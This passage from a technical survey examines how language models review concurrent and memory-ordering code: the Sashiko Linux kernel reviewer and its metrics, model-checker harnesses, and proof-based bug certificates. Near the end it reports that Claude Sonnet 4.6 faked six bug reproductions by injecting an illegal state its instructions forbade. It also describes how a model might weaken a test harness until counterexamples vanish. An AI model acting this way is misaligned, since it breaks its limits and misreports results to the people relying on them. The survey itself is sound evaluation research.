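*ConcurBugBench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, should come closer to real review. It has nearly 200 real bugs from programs in Go, Rust, C and C++. An agent must find each bug, write a test that triggers it reliably, and repair it. Concurrency bugs share no single symptom, such as a crash, so the lab is building a separate check for each bug.

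DAPLab has not reported any results from the benchmark, which it still listed as in progress in early December 2026. The number of bugs and the tasks may change before release. The lab also has not said how many of the bugs, if any, involve memory order. Such bugs would need special treatment at the second stage, because an agent could correctly diagnose missing release ordering but fail to reproduce the bug because the test machine had an x86 processor.

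### Race-free programs with the wrong memory order

In code that uses only locks, a reviewer who can find data races has little need to think about weak memory. By the data-race-freedom guarantee, which Holter and colleagues cite, a program that has no data races under sequential consistency behaves as sequential consistency predicts even on a weaker memory model. The reviewer can imagine the threads taking turns, look for races, and ignore reordering if there are none. Good results on race benchmarks therefore carry over well to this kind of code.

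The C++ standard limits the guarantee to programs that synchronise only through locks and sequentially consistent atomic operations. Most of the lock-free faults described so far involve relaxed, acquire or release operations, which the guarantee does not cover.

Without the guarantee, a program can have no data race and still be wrong. For example, message passing can fail if every operation is a relaxed atomic. But two threads can safely count events with relaxed additions to an atomic counter if the program reads the total only after both have finished. Neither program has a data race, because all the shared variables are atomic, so even a perfect race finder could not tell the wrong program from the correct one.

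The definition in Bayer and colleagues' prompt has the same effect. It requires all accesses to a location to be atomic if several threads use it at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. A program whose shared variables are all atomic meets this requirement whatever memory orders it uses.

Whether a race finder can catch a missing release in the Treiber stack's push depends on how the program creates nodes and accesses their fields. Of the 45 versions of push, 18 lack a release. If the fields are ordinary variables, those 18 have a data race, so a good race finder could tell them from the 27 safe versions. If the program instead creates a pool of nodes before the threads start, makes their fields atomic, and accesses those fields with relaxed operations, none of the 45 versions has a data race, but in the same 18 a thread can still pop a node and read an old value from it.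 A language model that always answered "no race" would then be right about all 45 versions but would find none of the faults.

The ring buffer in DPDK failed in this way. Another thread saw its two counters change in an order that produced an impossible item count. Because the counters were atomic, finding every data race in the library would not have revealed the fault.

Some data races occur only in executions that sequential consistency forbids. For example, if hazard pointers use only release and acquire operations, one thread can free a node while another is reading it. A reviewer who imagines the threads taking turns will miss that execution and conclude that the code is safe.

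Race benchmarks are more useful for ruling out language models as reviewers than for approving them. A model that can't identify which accesses may happen at the same time is unlikely to identify which ones need ordering, but one that can may still get the ordering wrong. Jain and Purandare, whose study also drew on longer SV-COMP programs, found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 were all good at finding data races and deadlocks under sequential consistency but struggled with the litmus tests.

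## Language model review of Linux kernel patches

Language models review new Linux kernel patches before anyone knows what is wrong with them, whereas the benchmarks so far used programs with labelled faults. Kernel code is hard to review because much of it relies on atomic operations, barriers and RCU, and the same code has to run on x86, Arm and several other kinds of processor.

Kernel developers send patches to public mailing lists, where others comment on them, and the maintainer of the affected part of the kernel decides whether to accept them. In March 2026 Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, announced Sashiko, which adds a language model's review to this process. It is probably the largest public deployment on code of this kind. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, writes that Sashiko uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to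 the main kernel list and several others. Google donates the computing time. The Linux Foundation owns Sashiko's code, which also works with Claude and other language models.

### The eleven stages

According to its README, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* project divides a review into eleven stages. The language model examines the patch from different angles in the first seven stages, then sorts, checks and reports its findings in the last four.

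| Stage | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Judge the aim and overall design of the change |
| 2 | Compare the code with the claims in the commit message |
| 3 | Trace the execution for logic errors and unhandled failures |
| 4 | Look for memory leaks, use of freed memory and other lifetime faults |
| 5 | Look for deadlocks, RCU violations and other concurrency faults |
| 6 | Look for security holes, such as overflows and leaks of uninitialised memory |
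| 7 | Check driver code for correct use of the hardware, including memory barriers |
| 8 | Merge duplicate and overlapping findings |
| 9 | Resolve conflicts between findings and concerns dismissed earlier |
| 10 | Verify the remaining findings and estimate their severity |
| 11 | Write the report as an ordinary mailing-list reply |

Stage 5 covers RCU. An RCU reader marks the start and end of the section of code in which it uses a shared object, and writers wait only for those sections to end. A reader that keeps using a pointer after its section ends may therefore read freed memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Review Checklist for RCU Patches*, written for human reviewers, treats leaking a pointer this way as just as bad as letting one escape from under a lock, unless a separate lock or a reference count protects the object.

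The same checklist, which is part of the Linux kernel source, also requires developers who update RCU-protected data with atomic operations instead of a lock to be ready to describe how they handled memory barriers on weakly ordered machines. It classifies even x86 as weakly ordered.

Missing barriers are harder to find than leaked pointers. A reviewer can often find a leaked pointer by reading one function and noting where the protected section ends. Finding a missing barrier requires locating the code in another thread that accesses the same data and working out what values that thread could read. A general instruction to look for RCU violations covers both checks, but a language model may well be much better at finding leaked pointers.

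The README mentions memory barriers only in stage 7, which concerns drivers. A network driver, for example, writes a packet's description to memory, then writes to a register on the network card to announce it. If the second write reaches the card before the first is visible to it, the card may read an old description. This is the message-passing pattern with a device as the reader. A missing release in a lock-free queue elsewhere in the kernel would have to come up in stage 5, as a question of thread safety.

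Stages 8 to 10 are meant to keep bad findings away from developers. Suppose a patch makes the compare-and-swap in a stack's push relaxed. In stage 5, the language model might report that another processor can read the new node before its contents arrive. In stage 4, while examining the node's lifetime, it might dismiss the same danger because pop loads `top` with acquire. That would be a mistake, since the acquire has no release to pair with. Stage 8 would merge the finding with any similar ones, and in stage 9 the language model would have to check the code to decide whether the finding or the dismissal is right. In stage 10 it would check the finding again.

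Each of these steps can also discard a report of a real bug. A language model may describe a problem correctly and then dismiss it, as often happened in Bayer and colleagues' race tests. According to the README, stage 9 only removes findings, so it would not restore a concern that every earlier stage had dismissed. The README does not mention running herd7 or a model checker at any stage, so the checks seem to consist of a language model rereading the code.

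Even so, the checking may be the most valuable part of the system, according to a comment on the news site LWN by a developer of Lustre, a file system closely related to the kernel. The developer, Paf (2026, *Sashiko*), considers it fairly easy to connect a language model to a code base but hard to build the steps that validate what it finds.

### Chris Mason's review prompts

Sashiko's instructions grew out of prompts that Chris Mason, a kernel developer, first wrote for Claude. They consist of a general review procedure and guides to individual parts of the kernel. In December 2025, Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, praised them for recording rules that the kernel's documentation leaves out. Much of the kernel depends on such unwritten rules. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how kernel bugs are found and fixed, lists the order in which threads must take locks and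 the waiting periods of RCU among the rules that no test suite encodes.

In January 2026 Mason split the review into separate tasks. Mason (2026), in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates*, explains that a script first divides a large patch into chunks and extracts the changed functions, the data types, and a call graph showing which functions call which. The language model then reviews each chunk separately. Other tasks check earlier mailing-list discussions and any claim that the patch fixes an older commit. According to Mason, the new version catches more bugs and often costs less, because the language model's input no longer includes the whole patch at every step.

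This division is less suited to bugs that involve a release write and the acquire read that pairs with it. The two run in different threads, and the functions that contain them need not call each other, so a call graph may not connect them. If the two are in different chunks, the language model has to look up the missing one each time.

Code comments can help a language model identify which barriers pair together. In June 2026 developers discussed a patch that added release writes to the kernel's debugging code for calls between processors. One argued that the existing comment on the acquire side was enough, while another wanted it to name the release it paired with. Thomas Gleixner, a senior maintainer, replied that every barrier must have an explanation, and that it is "a pain having to do detective work" to find the pairing. A language model that reads one side of an uncommented pair must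 also search for the other side. However, a model that trusts comments will miss a wrong one and might be misled by it.

The guides may contain errors. In April 2026 Mason told other developers that the guides were "mostly AI generated", and encouraged a maintainer of the memory-management code to improve the ones for that area. A maintainer can improve every later review by correcting a guide once, but until someone does, a false statement about which operations act as barriers could cause the same mistake in many reviews.

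Mason designed the prompts to find bugs that a patch introduces, not to decide whether the problem it claims to solve is real. That would be a weakness with a patch like the September 2025 qspinlock patch, which proposed stronger ordering because of a mistaken diagnosis. Stronger ordering seldom breaks anything, so a reviewer looking only for new bugs could reasonably find none. Mason makes an exception for fixes to crashes found by syzkaller, a program that tests the kernel with unusual sequences of system calls. For these, the language model also checks whether the reported bug is real.

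The kernel's networking developers also use Mason's prompts. Their instructions, NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, offer a single-prompt mode for small and medium patches and recommend the version with separate tasks for large ones. The prompts include a separate guide to false positives.

### What the 53 per cent figure measures

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line to the commit message, naming the commit that introduced the bug. Gushchin reports that Sashiko found 53 per cent of an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs identified by these tags, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He attributes the rise to better language models, changes to the review stages, and better prompts for individual parts of the kernel. The README gives a figure of 53.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

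With 1,000 bugs, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 56 per cent. The figure may understate Sashiko's ability to find bugs that are visible in the code, because the sample includes build failures and performance problems that a reviewer could hardly find by reading. Because the fixes are recent, the language model is less likely to have seen them during training.

Gushchin's selection method guaranteed that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, because a bug caught before the patch is merged never enters the kernel and never needs a "Fixes:" tag. The README's suggestion that Sashiko is in some sense "already above the human level" therefore goes too far. In a sample of bugs that people had caught during review, humans would score 100 per cent by construction, and nobody knows how many of those bugs Sashiko would find. The measurement does support the narrower but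 still impressive claim that adding Sashiko to the existing human review could have flagged about half of the known bugs that got through.

A memory-ordering fault gets a tag only after somebody has noticed it and traced it to a commit, which can take years. The faulty memory orders in Apache Kudu's search tree stayed almost unchanged for 11 years before tests on Arm exposed them. Any kernel faults that are still undiscovered are missing from the sample, and they may well be harder for a language model to spot than the known ones.

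Every commit in the sample contains a bug, so the test can't measure the false-positive rate. A reviewer could raise its score by listing dozens of possible faults for every patch, as long as one matched the eventual fix. Gushchin says that false positives are much harder to measure, and that reviews are "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes dwell on trivial issues. The README gives a false-positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false positives as being in a grey zone.

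That 20 per cent probably means that at most one finding in five is wrong, since people arrived at it by reading Sashiko's reviews. It could instead mean that Sashiko raises a false alarm on one sound patch in five, in which case the burden could be much larger. For example, if one patch in ten had a bug and Sashiko caught 53 per cent of those bugs, only about 23 per cent of the patches it flagged would have the bug it reported.

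Gushchin asked for a vetted set of perfect commits to measure this properly. That set would be hard to assemble because developers may not have found all the bugs in a commit that looks clean. In Bai and colleagues' data, at least 4.1 per cent of fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. A tester could also use the "Fixes:" tags to match each faulty commit with its later repair, then have Sashiko review the commit with and without that repair, as in Hu and colleagues' paired design.

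### How much of this concerns memory ordering

Neither the announcement nor the README breaks down the 53 per cent by type of bug. If 10 of the 1,000 bugs concerned memory ordering, finding all 10 rather than none would have raised Sashiko's total by only one percentage point.

Bai and colleagues examined 6,946 fixed kernel bugs that had been reported by syzbot, Google's automated service for running syzkaller. In 10.9 per cent of cases, the fix edited a locking or memory-ordering primitive, which gives an idea of how common related bugs are. This is far more than the 0.03 per cent of changes that Google classed under memory models and concurrency in its move to Arm, but Google's figure is a share of all changes in a migration rather than of bug fixes. The kernel figure also includes ordinary locks, which probably account for most of it. The survey's example is a deadlock in which two paths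 through the kernel took the same pair of locks in opposite orders.

Even if as many as 109 of Gushchin's 1,000 bugs were of this kind, Sashiko's ability to find them would remain in doubt. It would have found about 59 per cent of the other bugs if it had found none of the 109, and about 47 per cent if it had found all of them, and both rates are plausible.

Concurrency bugs are also harder to confirm. Bai and colleagues found that 44.7 per cent of them came without a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug again, compared with 22.4 per cent of other bugs. Without a reproducer, a maintainer who doubts a language model's explanation cannot check it by running the program before and after the change.

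As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a language model correctly or falsely reporting a missing barrier in a kernel patch, or of anyone tracing such a fault to a patch that Sashiko had passed. Given how many patches Sashiko reviews, some such cases have probably occurred. Sashiko publishes its reviews, so a researcher could measure how many of its barrier reports are correct by collecting the reviews that mention barriers, reducing the code in each to a litmus test, and checking it with herd7 under the kernel's memory model. To measure how many faults Sashiko misses, the researcher could start from known ordering fixes and have it review the commits that introduced the faults.

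### Useful catches and unwanted reports

Kernel developers soon began arguing about the value of the reviews. The day after the announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the memory-management code, replied that Sashiko was often "very confused" and produced a lot more noise than Mason's prompts did with Claude. But it had found real bugs in Stoakes's patches, which Stoakes was about to fix. Stoakes wanted fewer false positives before Sashiko began emailing its reviews to developers, but was already consulting the reviews on the website.

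Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, reports that Andrew Morton, another memory-management maintainer, soon came to expect people who submitted patches to read and answer the reviews. This moves the work of sorting good findings from bad ones to the patch's author, who may be less able to do it. In comments on LWN (2025) about Mason's prompts, one reader pointed out that an expert can dismiss a mistaken finding almost immediately, while a junior developer has to study every one. The same reader suggested looking over the patch before reading the language model's review, to avoid being swayed.

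False alarms about memory ordering could be especially harmful. To reject one, the patch author has to show that no execution allowed by the memory model produces the fault, and adding a barrier is easier. The unnecessary barrier may slow the code down, and later readers will look for a matching barrier that doesn't exist.

Another complaint was that Sashiko reported bugs the patch's author had not caused. Its instructions tell the language model to read the surrounding code, so it can find old bugs and report them to whoever edited nearby. Brian Exelbierd tested this with data from Sashiko's public interface. According to LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026), most reviews contained no comments on code outside the patch, but those that did often had several, so an average would describe few authors' experience well.

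The analysis probably undercounts old bugs. Exelbierd searched for phrases such as "pre-existing", so the analysis counts an old bug only if Sashiko labels it as old. A reader pointed to a review of a light-sensor driver that covered only old problems, but the search would probably have missed it. Exelbierd replied that using a language model to classify the findings would have required extensive training and checking.

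Paul McKenney, who maintains the kernel's RCU code, commented that unrelated bugs still need fixing, though not necessarily by the person who sent the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer. This seems the right way to divide the work. Restricting the language model to the changed lines would reduce unwanted reports, but it would also hide the other half of many barrier pairs. It would be better to let the model read beyond the changed lines and to report bugs that predate the patch to the maintainer instead of the patch's author.

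Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over the kernel, supported using the tools. During a July dispute over Sashiko, he called AI a tool and "clearly a useful one", according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026). *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by October, maintainers had decided to stop requiring labels on patches written with a language model's help. Without those labels, it will be harder to find out whether Sashiko reviews code by language models as well as it reviews code by people.

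Corbet considers it reasonably well demonstrated that language models can find obscure problems in human-written code, but worries that kernel developers could lose the habit of reviewing code themselves and then lose the donated computing time too. Maintainers are under pressure to review less. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review, not writing code, has always limited how fast large open-source projects develop. If maintainers do review less, the 53 per cent figure will no longer describe their situation, because it covers bugs that got past human reviewers, and Sashiko would also have to catch the bugs that people now stop.

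The networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski has tried to reduce the number of invented findings. According to Posch, Kicinski wrote in August that there was now a budget for using Meta's language models to review patches, and that several leading language models were reviewing each patch. Two language models are unlikely to invent the same fault independently, so a finding that only one reports deserves more suspicion. But comparing findings would not expose a misunderstanding that the models share. In Jain and Purandare's study, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o must have been wrong together on at least two of the four coherence tests. If the models reviewing a patch all use Mason's prompts, any mistakes in the prompts may also affect all of them.

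## Language models that use model checkers

A language model that suspects a patch is missing a memory barrier may not be able to settle the question by rereading the code. The model checker GenMC could settle it, often within seconds, but only for a program that someone has written for it to check. Kokologiannakis and Vafeiadis describe GenMC as a tool for verifying "bounded clients" of concurrent algorithms. A language model can write such a client, or harness, faster than an engineer can, but GenMC can find the bug only if the harness would expose it.

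### From a suspicion to a counterexample

A review with a model checker has five steps:

1. The language model copies the suspect code out of the project, along with the types and functions it needs.
2. It writes a harness that calls the code from several threads, and adds assertions about the results.
3. It runs the checker.
4. If the checker reports an error, the language model reads the counterexample and decides whether the code or the harness is at fault.
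5. It changes its verdict, the harness or the code, and runs the checker again.

For the faulty Treiber push, which has `relaxed` where its compare-and-swap needs `release`, two threads are enough:

```cpp
void writer() { push(42); }
void reader() { int v; if (pop(&v)) assert(v == 42); }
// main starts both threads and waits for them to finish
```

GenMC would report a data race on `next`, the first node field that pop reads, and print an execution much like the three-step counterexample given earlier. The two racing lines, the write in push and the read in pop, are both correct. The language model still has to infer that the compare-and-swap should have created the missing happens-before link, which requires understanding memory orders.

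The next run tests that understanding. If the language model attributes the race to push's first load of `top` and makes that load an acquire, GenMC reports the same race. If it makes both fields of the node atomic, the race disappears, but the reader can still see the fields' previous contents, and GenMC reports that instead. If it gives the compare-and-swap release ordering, GenMC reports no errors, and the reader can only find the stack empty or pop 42.

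A clean run is harder to interpret than a counterexample, since it covers only what the harness does.

### The Delft experiments

Dumitriu's thesis seems to be the closest published test of this loop under a weak memory model, although its language model writes code instead of reviewing it. The language model receives a function with a gap, such as a Treiber stack's pop without the lines that read and replace `top`, and short instructions that leave out the memory orders. Scripts check that the answer fits the gap and compiles, and then run single-threaded unit tests. If the code passes, GenMC checks it under RC11 with a harness prepared in advance. After a failure, the language model receives its last attempt and GenMC's counterexample. It has ten rounds to produce code that GenMC accepts.

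Dumitriu also extended GenMC to check hazard pointers. The extension tracks when threads protect, stop protecting and retire each address, and reports any order of events that the protocol forbids. It found the known use-after-free in the Harris list. It reported no violations in the Michael–Scott lock-free queue after exploring 28,902 complete executions in about seven minutes. The thesis sketches a proof that every sequence the extension rejects breaks the protocol, which would rule out false alarms but not missed violations.

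The language models were small because they had to run on a workstation with 32 GB of memory. In a first comparison, each model had ten runs at writing the Treiber stack's pop. Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) produced code that compiled every time, and GenMC accepted two of its answers. Code Llama's code compiled in six runs and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's in one, and GenMC accepted none of their answers.

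Dumitriu then ran Qwen2.5-Coder on the same task with and without the counterexamples. With them, 7 of 10 runs ended in code that GenMC accepted, against 3 of 10 without. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time even if the counterexamples made no difference. In a follow-up, both versions started from code with a concurrency error and had no limit on rounds. The one with counterexamples succeeded in 6 rounds and 55 seconds, while the other was still failing after more than 100 attempts and 15 minutes. The thesis doesn't test a version that tells the language model only that its code failed, so it's unclear how much of any benefit came from seeing the failing execution rather than just learning that the code had failed.

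A case from hardware design also suggests the details help. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a language model could not repair a bug planted in a RISC-V processor until it received one of the assertions the bug violated. It then found and fixed the bug without being told where it was.

Qwen2.5-Coder produced at least some accepted code for all 20 combinations of data structure and specification that Dumitriu tried:

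| Function the language model completed | Combinations | Runs ending in accepted code |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a lock | 7 | 60–100% |
| Removing an item from a queue | 4 | 50–80% |
| The same, with hazard pointers | 2 | 50–70% |
| Removing an item from a stack | 5 | 40–100% |
| The same, with hazard pointers | 2 | 40–50% |

Successful runs took between 4 and 42 seconds on average. The original version of one stack had a known concurrency error, and the loop found a version with stronger memory orders that passed. A reviewer who proposes repairs would have to do something similar.

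These are good results for such a small language model, but the task was easier than review. All the structures were well known, and Qwen2.5-Coder may have seen their code in training. (Dumitriu avoided online language models partly because some seemed to look up existing data structures.) The language model also completed only one function of each structure. For the Treiber stack that was pop, so it never had to choose the memory order in push. Above all, it didn't write the harness.

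Accepted code could also still have faults that the check did not cover. The thesis prints a dequeue function that the loop produced and accepted, although the function specifies release ordering for a failed compare-and-swap. The C standard forbids this because a failed compare-and-swap writes nothing. The same function contains an instruction to discard every execution in which its final compare-and-swap fails. Harnesses often do this to keep the search small. However, the RCU fault that Kissig and colleagues found arises only after a failed compare-and-swap, so a check with such an instruction in the retry loop would miss it.

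Nobody seems to have published a similar test with a leading 2026 language model, or a test in which a language model judges existing lock-free code with a checker's help.

### KAME: a lock-free library checked in two layers

KAME is open-source software that controls laboratory instruments. Its threads share a tree of settings and measurements through a lock-free library that has been in use for 16 years. *Formally Verified Lock-Free Software Transactional Memory for Scientific Measurement* (Kitagawa, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 helped check this library. Claude assisted with GenMC test programs, stress tests, scripts, and specifications in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Kitagawa, who develops KAME, reviewed all the specifications and scripts. Every reported result is the direct output of GenMC or of TLC, the model checker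 for TLA+.

The lower layer of the library is a shared pointer that counts its users, so that no thread frees an object while another is reading it. To save space, it keeps a small counter in the three lowest bits of the pointer, which are otherwise always zero. A reader increments this counter to pin the object. If another thread replaces the pointer while the object is pinned, it moves the count to a second counter stored with the object. The upper layer uses these pointers to build the tree. To give a reader a consistent view of a whole branch, it gathers the data below a node in four phases, each of which other threads can interrupt.

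Checking both layers together would have produced far too many states, so Kitagawa checked them separately. The upper layer's specification treats each shared-pointer operation as a single step that always works. That assumption depends on the lower layer, which is checked in two ways. According to KAME's *TLA+ Model Walkthrough*, TLC explores possible interleavings of the threads' steps under sequential consistency, and GenMC checks the memory orders. KAME's *Formal Verification Coverage Overview* reports 18 GenMC programs with up to about 1.17 million executions, and 66.5 million TLC states for two threads.

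TLC checked the upper layer only for trees of two or three levels with two children, and only with two or three threads. With two threads, it finished every configuration, but for one of them it checked only safety and not whether the threads keep making progress. With three threads, it finished some configurations, the largest with 541 million states, and others would have taken too long. Kitagawa extends the safety results to deeper and wider trees with a written argument that each level repeats the same steps and the children are interchangeable. The extension to more threads is only a conjecture, based on the observation that a two-level tree takes the same six shapes with three threads as with two, although the number of states grows about a thousandfold.

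In this split, GenMC checks the shared pointer, and TLC checks the tree as though operations on different pointers happened one at a time. Both checks could miss a reordering between operations on two nodes' pointers, as in store buffering, if the library's memory orders permit it. KAME also runs GenMC on standalone C programs that copy the library's memory orders, so the check doesn't cover later changes to those orders until somebody updates the copy. The TLA+ specifications leave out some of the library's shortcuts, which only the stress tests cover.

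Neither checker found a safety fault in the library. Users had reported no data corruption in 16 years, so a clean result was likely even if the tests were poor. The case is therefore better evidence that a language model can take over much of the drafting than that its tests would catch a wrong memory order. The work also depended heavily on Kitagawa's review, and few maintainers have both the time and the knowledge to check such specifications line by line.

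### A harness that passes the faulty push

The following test of the stack looks sensible. Two threads push at the same time, so their compare-and-swaps can collide, and the main thread then checks that neither item got lost:

```cpp
int main() {
    std::thread a(push, 1), b(push, 2);
    a.join(); b.join();                 // wait for both threads
    int x = 0, y = 0;
    assert(pop(&x) && pop(&y));
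    assert(x + y == 3);
}
```

With the faulty push, GenMC would correctly report no error in this test. Waiting for a thread to finish creates a happens-before link from everything the thread did, so the main thread always sees complete nodes. Each pushing thread can see a pointer to the other's node before the node's contents are visible, but push only copies that pointer and never follows it. All 45 versions of push pass this test, including the 18 faulty ones.

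A language model might write this harness because most unit tests have the same structure. It might also start with a better harness and change it to this one. After GenMC reports a race between push and pop, the language model could decide that the program never pops during a push, add the two `join` calls, and take the clean run as confirmation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, point out that an added assumption can remove any counterexample, so its disappearance proves nothing. Their tool has Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 write the conditions under which each function of a C or Rust program is safe to call. When the language model proposes a stricter condition to rule out a counterexample, a solver checks that the function's callers meet it. While checking a small operating system, the tool rejected 95 proposals in 611 rounds of revision.

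A weak assertion can have the same effect even if the threads do overlap. In the version of the stack that takes its nodes from a pool with atomic fields, there is no data race for GenMC to report, so only the assertion can reveal the fault. If the fields start at 0 and the writer also pushes 0, the reader's assertion that it popped 0 passes even when the reader gets the old value. Pushing 42 and asserting that 42 was popped would expose the fault.

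The result also depends on the checker's settings. Rust's *(WIP) Documentation for Miri-GenMC* describes an option that treats every atomic operation as sequentially consistent. This can reduce the number of executions to explore, which makes the option tempting when a check is too slow, but it hides every bug that depends on weak memory. With that option, an equivalent push in Rust would pass even the good harness.

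### How good harnesses are in practice

Human-written harnesses provide a baseline. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 sets of harnesses and settings from 24 C and Rust projects that use CBMC and Kani, two bounded model checkers that engineers mostly apply to individual functions. Only about 5 per cent of the sets showed signs of AI assistance. In 35 harnesses across ten projects, the stated property differed from what its author apparently meant. This is probably an undercount, because a researcher reviewed only the candidates that GPT-6.1-sol picked out.

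Most of the harnesses were also narrow by design. Their median length was seven lines, 63 per cent restricted the inputs, and 54 per cent set limits on loops. Median code coverage within each harness's scope was 98 per cent, but coverage is weak evidence that the memory orders are correct. The harness with the two `join` calls can run every line of `push` and still miss the fault.

Language models had more trouble describing a whole system. The benchmark SysMoBench gives them the source code of a real concurrent or distributed system and asks for a formal specification. According to the summary in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), leading language models wrote nearly flawless TLA+ syntax but scored about 46 per cent on matching the system's behaviour and 41 per cent on satisfying properties that experts had written. They tended to describe the textbook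 version of a protocol instead of the code they were given. A reviewer with this habit would be least reliable where an implementation departs from the textbook, for example by using a weaker memory order.

Newer language models do better, but a model checker on its own adds little. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for bugs in five large systems. It found 2 bugs with no special tools, 3 with the official TLA+ tools, which include the model checker, and 62 with the Specula tool, which repeatedly tests the language model's specifications against the running code. Across 48 systems, including several lock-free libraries, Specula found 249 bugs. Each system typically cost $57 and took just under four hours. One of the bugs was a deadlock in the GCC compiler's threading library that had gone unnoticed for at least five years.

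Of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce in the real code, 47.5 per cent were real bugs, while 48.8 per cent came from a mistake in the specification or from checking a property that the system was never meant to have. Without the reproduction step, a maintainer would have received about one false alarm for each real bug. Specula also had to repair its description of the code for all 48 systems.

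These figures come from specifications that let threads interleave but do not reorder memory operations. There is less evidence on weak memory. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), Claude and Codex agents wrote most of a large proof about a processor design. When they added atomic read-modify-write instructions to the memory model, their first rule made each write reach shared memory at the moment the instruction ran. They needed human guidance to find a rule that let a core commit to the write in advance. A checker that used the first rule could have missed executions that the processor allows.

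### Testing the harness

A clean run may mean only that the harness is poor, so the harness needs testing too. The simplest test is to add a condition that can't hold and see whether the checker reports an error. *KaPilot* (2026), which generates specifications for unsafe Rust code, does this after every successful check. If the checker still finds no error, it never reached the condition, and the earlier success is not evidence that the code is correct. But the harness with the two `join` calls would pass this test, because the main thread does pop an item, so the checker would reach an `assert(false)` placed after the first pop and report an error.

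A better check is whether the harness can reach the situation that matters. *CIR+CVN* (2026) has language models write descriptions of concurrent programs and checks that each program can still reach its intended goal. This check caught errors that every other check had missed. For the stack, the goal would be for one thread to pop a node pushed by another thread that is still running. This cannot happen in the harness with the `join` calls.

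Planting known bugs is a more general test. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) applies it to hardware designs. The system makes small faulty changes to the design, runs the same harness on each faulty version, and reports any missed faults to the language model, which then strengthens the harness. Good harnesses usually ended up catching 90 to 100 per cent of the faults.

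For lock-free code, the natural faults to plant are weaker memory orders. A correct Treiber stack offers three operations to weaken, if pop has the orders that Dumitriu explains:

| Order weakened to relaxed | Harness with `join` calls | Harness with simultaneous push and pop |
|---|---|---|
| Release in push's compare-and-swap | no error | error |
| Acquire in pop's load of `top` | no error | error |
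| Release in pop's compare-and-swap | no error | no error |

The first harness detects nothing, so the test immediately shows that it is inadequate. The same test would also reveal the problems with the harness that pushes 0 and the option that makes every operation sequentially consistent.

The second harness misses the change in the last row because the C++ rule for release sequences makes that change harmless. So when a checker reports no error after an order is weakened, either the harness is too weak or the original order was stronger than necessary. The result alone doesn't show which. A language model could too easily choose the second explanation to finish the task, so it should have to support that choice with an argument from the memory model's rules, as for any other claim that code is safe.

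The method is also hard to apply to code that may already be wrong. If every operation in a patch is relaxed, none can be weakened further. The reviewer can instead run the harness on a correct textbook stack with the same interface, and then on copies of it with planted faults. Some of those faults should be unrelated to memory orders. For example, removing the counter that protects the stack from the ABA problem would show whether the harness reuses freed nodes. Neither harness above does, so both would miss this fault.

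As another safeguard, Specula reproduces each violation in the real code, usually by adding pauses that force the threads into the order that triggers it. This works less well for weak memory, because a pause can delay a whole thread but can't make a processor carry out two writes out of order. Reproduction is also only reliable if the language model doesn't fake it. When Cheng and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet investigated 39 violations that were not real bugs. In six of them, it "reproduced" the bug by putting an illegal state directly into the running system, which its instructions forbade.

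A second, independently written harness protects against one-off mistakes such as a forgotten thread or an unlucky test value. It helps most if its author works from the documentation and hasn't seen the first harness or the code's memory orders. Two copies of one language model may still make the same mistake, such as wrongly assuming that the code follows the textbook, so both harnesses should be tested on the planted faults.

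For standard data structures, RELINCHE can remove much of the choice about which cases to test, because the client programs it covers include those where one thread pops while another pushes. The language model then has to supply only a simple reference version of the stack. A maintainer can check those few lines of ordinary code far more easily than a claim that a harness covers every case that matters.

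## Proofs and bug certificates that a machine can check

Instead of writing a harness for a model checker, a language model could use a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean to write a formal proof that the code has a bug or that it has none. A small core program in the proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A language model that makes many mistakes will waste time and money, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the core has a bug.

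A reviewer that reported only the bugs it could prove would have a specificity of 100 per cent, so all its alarms would be real even if only 3 changes in 10,000 had a bug, though its sensitivity could still be low.

### How Mizzle certifies a bug

*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) applies this idea to concurrent OCaml programs. Mizzle is an incorrectness logic, so a proof in it shows that at least one execution goes wrong, whereas most program logics are used to prove that none does. It runs inside Rocq and builds on Iris, a widely used framework for proofs about concurrent programs.

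The main example is a Treiber stack whose bug has nothing to do with memory order. Push reads the current list and puts the new value in front of it. The compare-and-swap should then check that the stack still holds the list that push read. Instead, the code reads the stack again and compares it with that fresh value, so the check misses any change made in between. In the test program, two threads each push a value and then pop one, and each asserts that its pop found something. One assertion can fail as follows:

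1. Both threads read the empty stack.
2. Thread 1 installs a list that holds only 1.
3. Thread 2 reads the stack again, finds thread 1's list, and replaces it with a list that holds only 2.
4. Thread 2 pops the 2. Thread 1 then finds the stack empty, and its assertion fails.

On an eight-core AMD machine, the test often had to run more than a thousand times before this happened.

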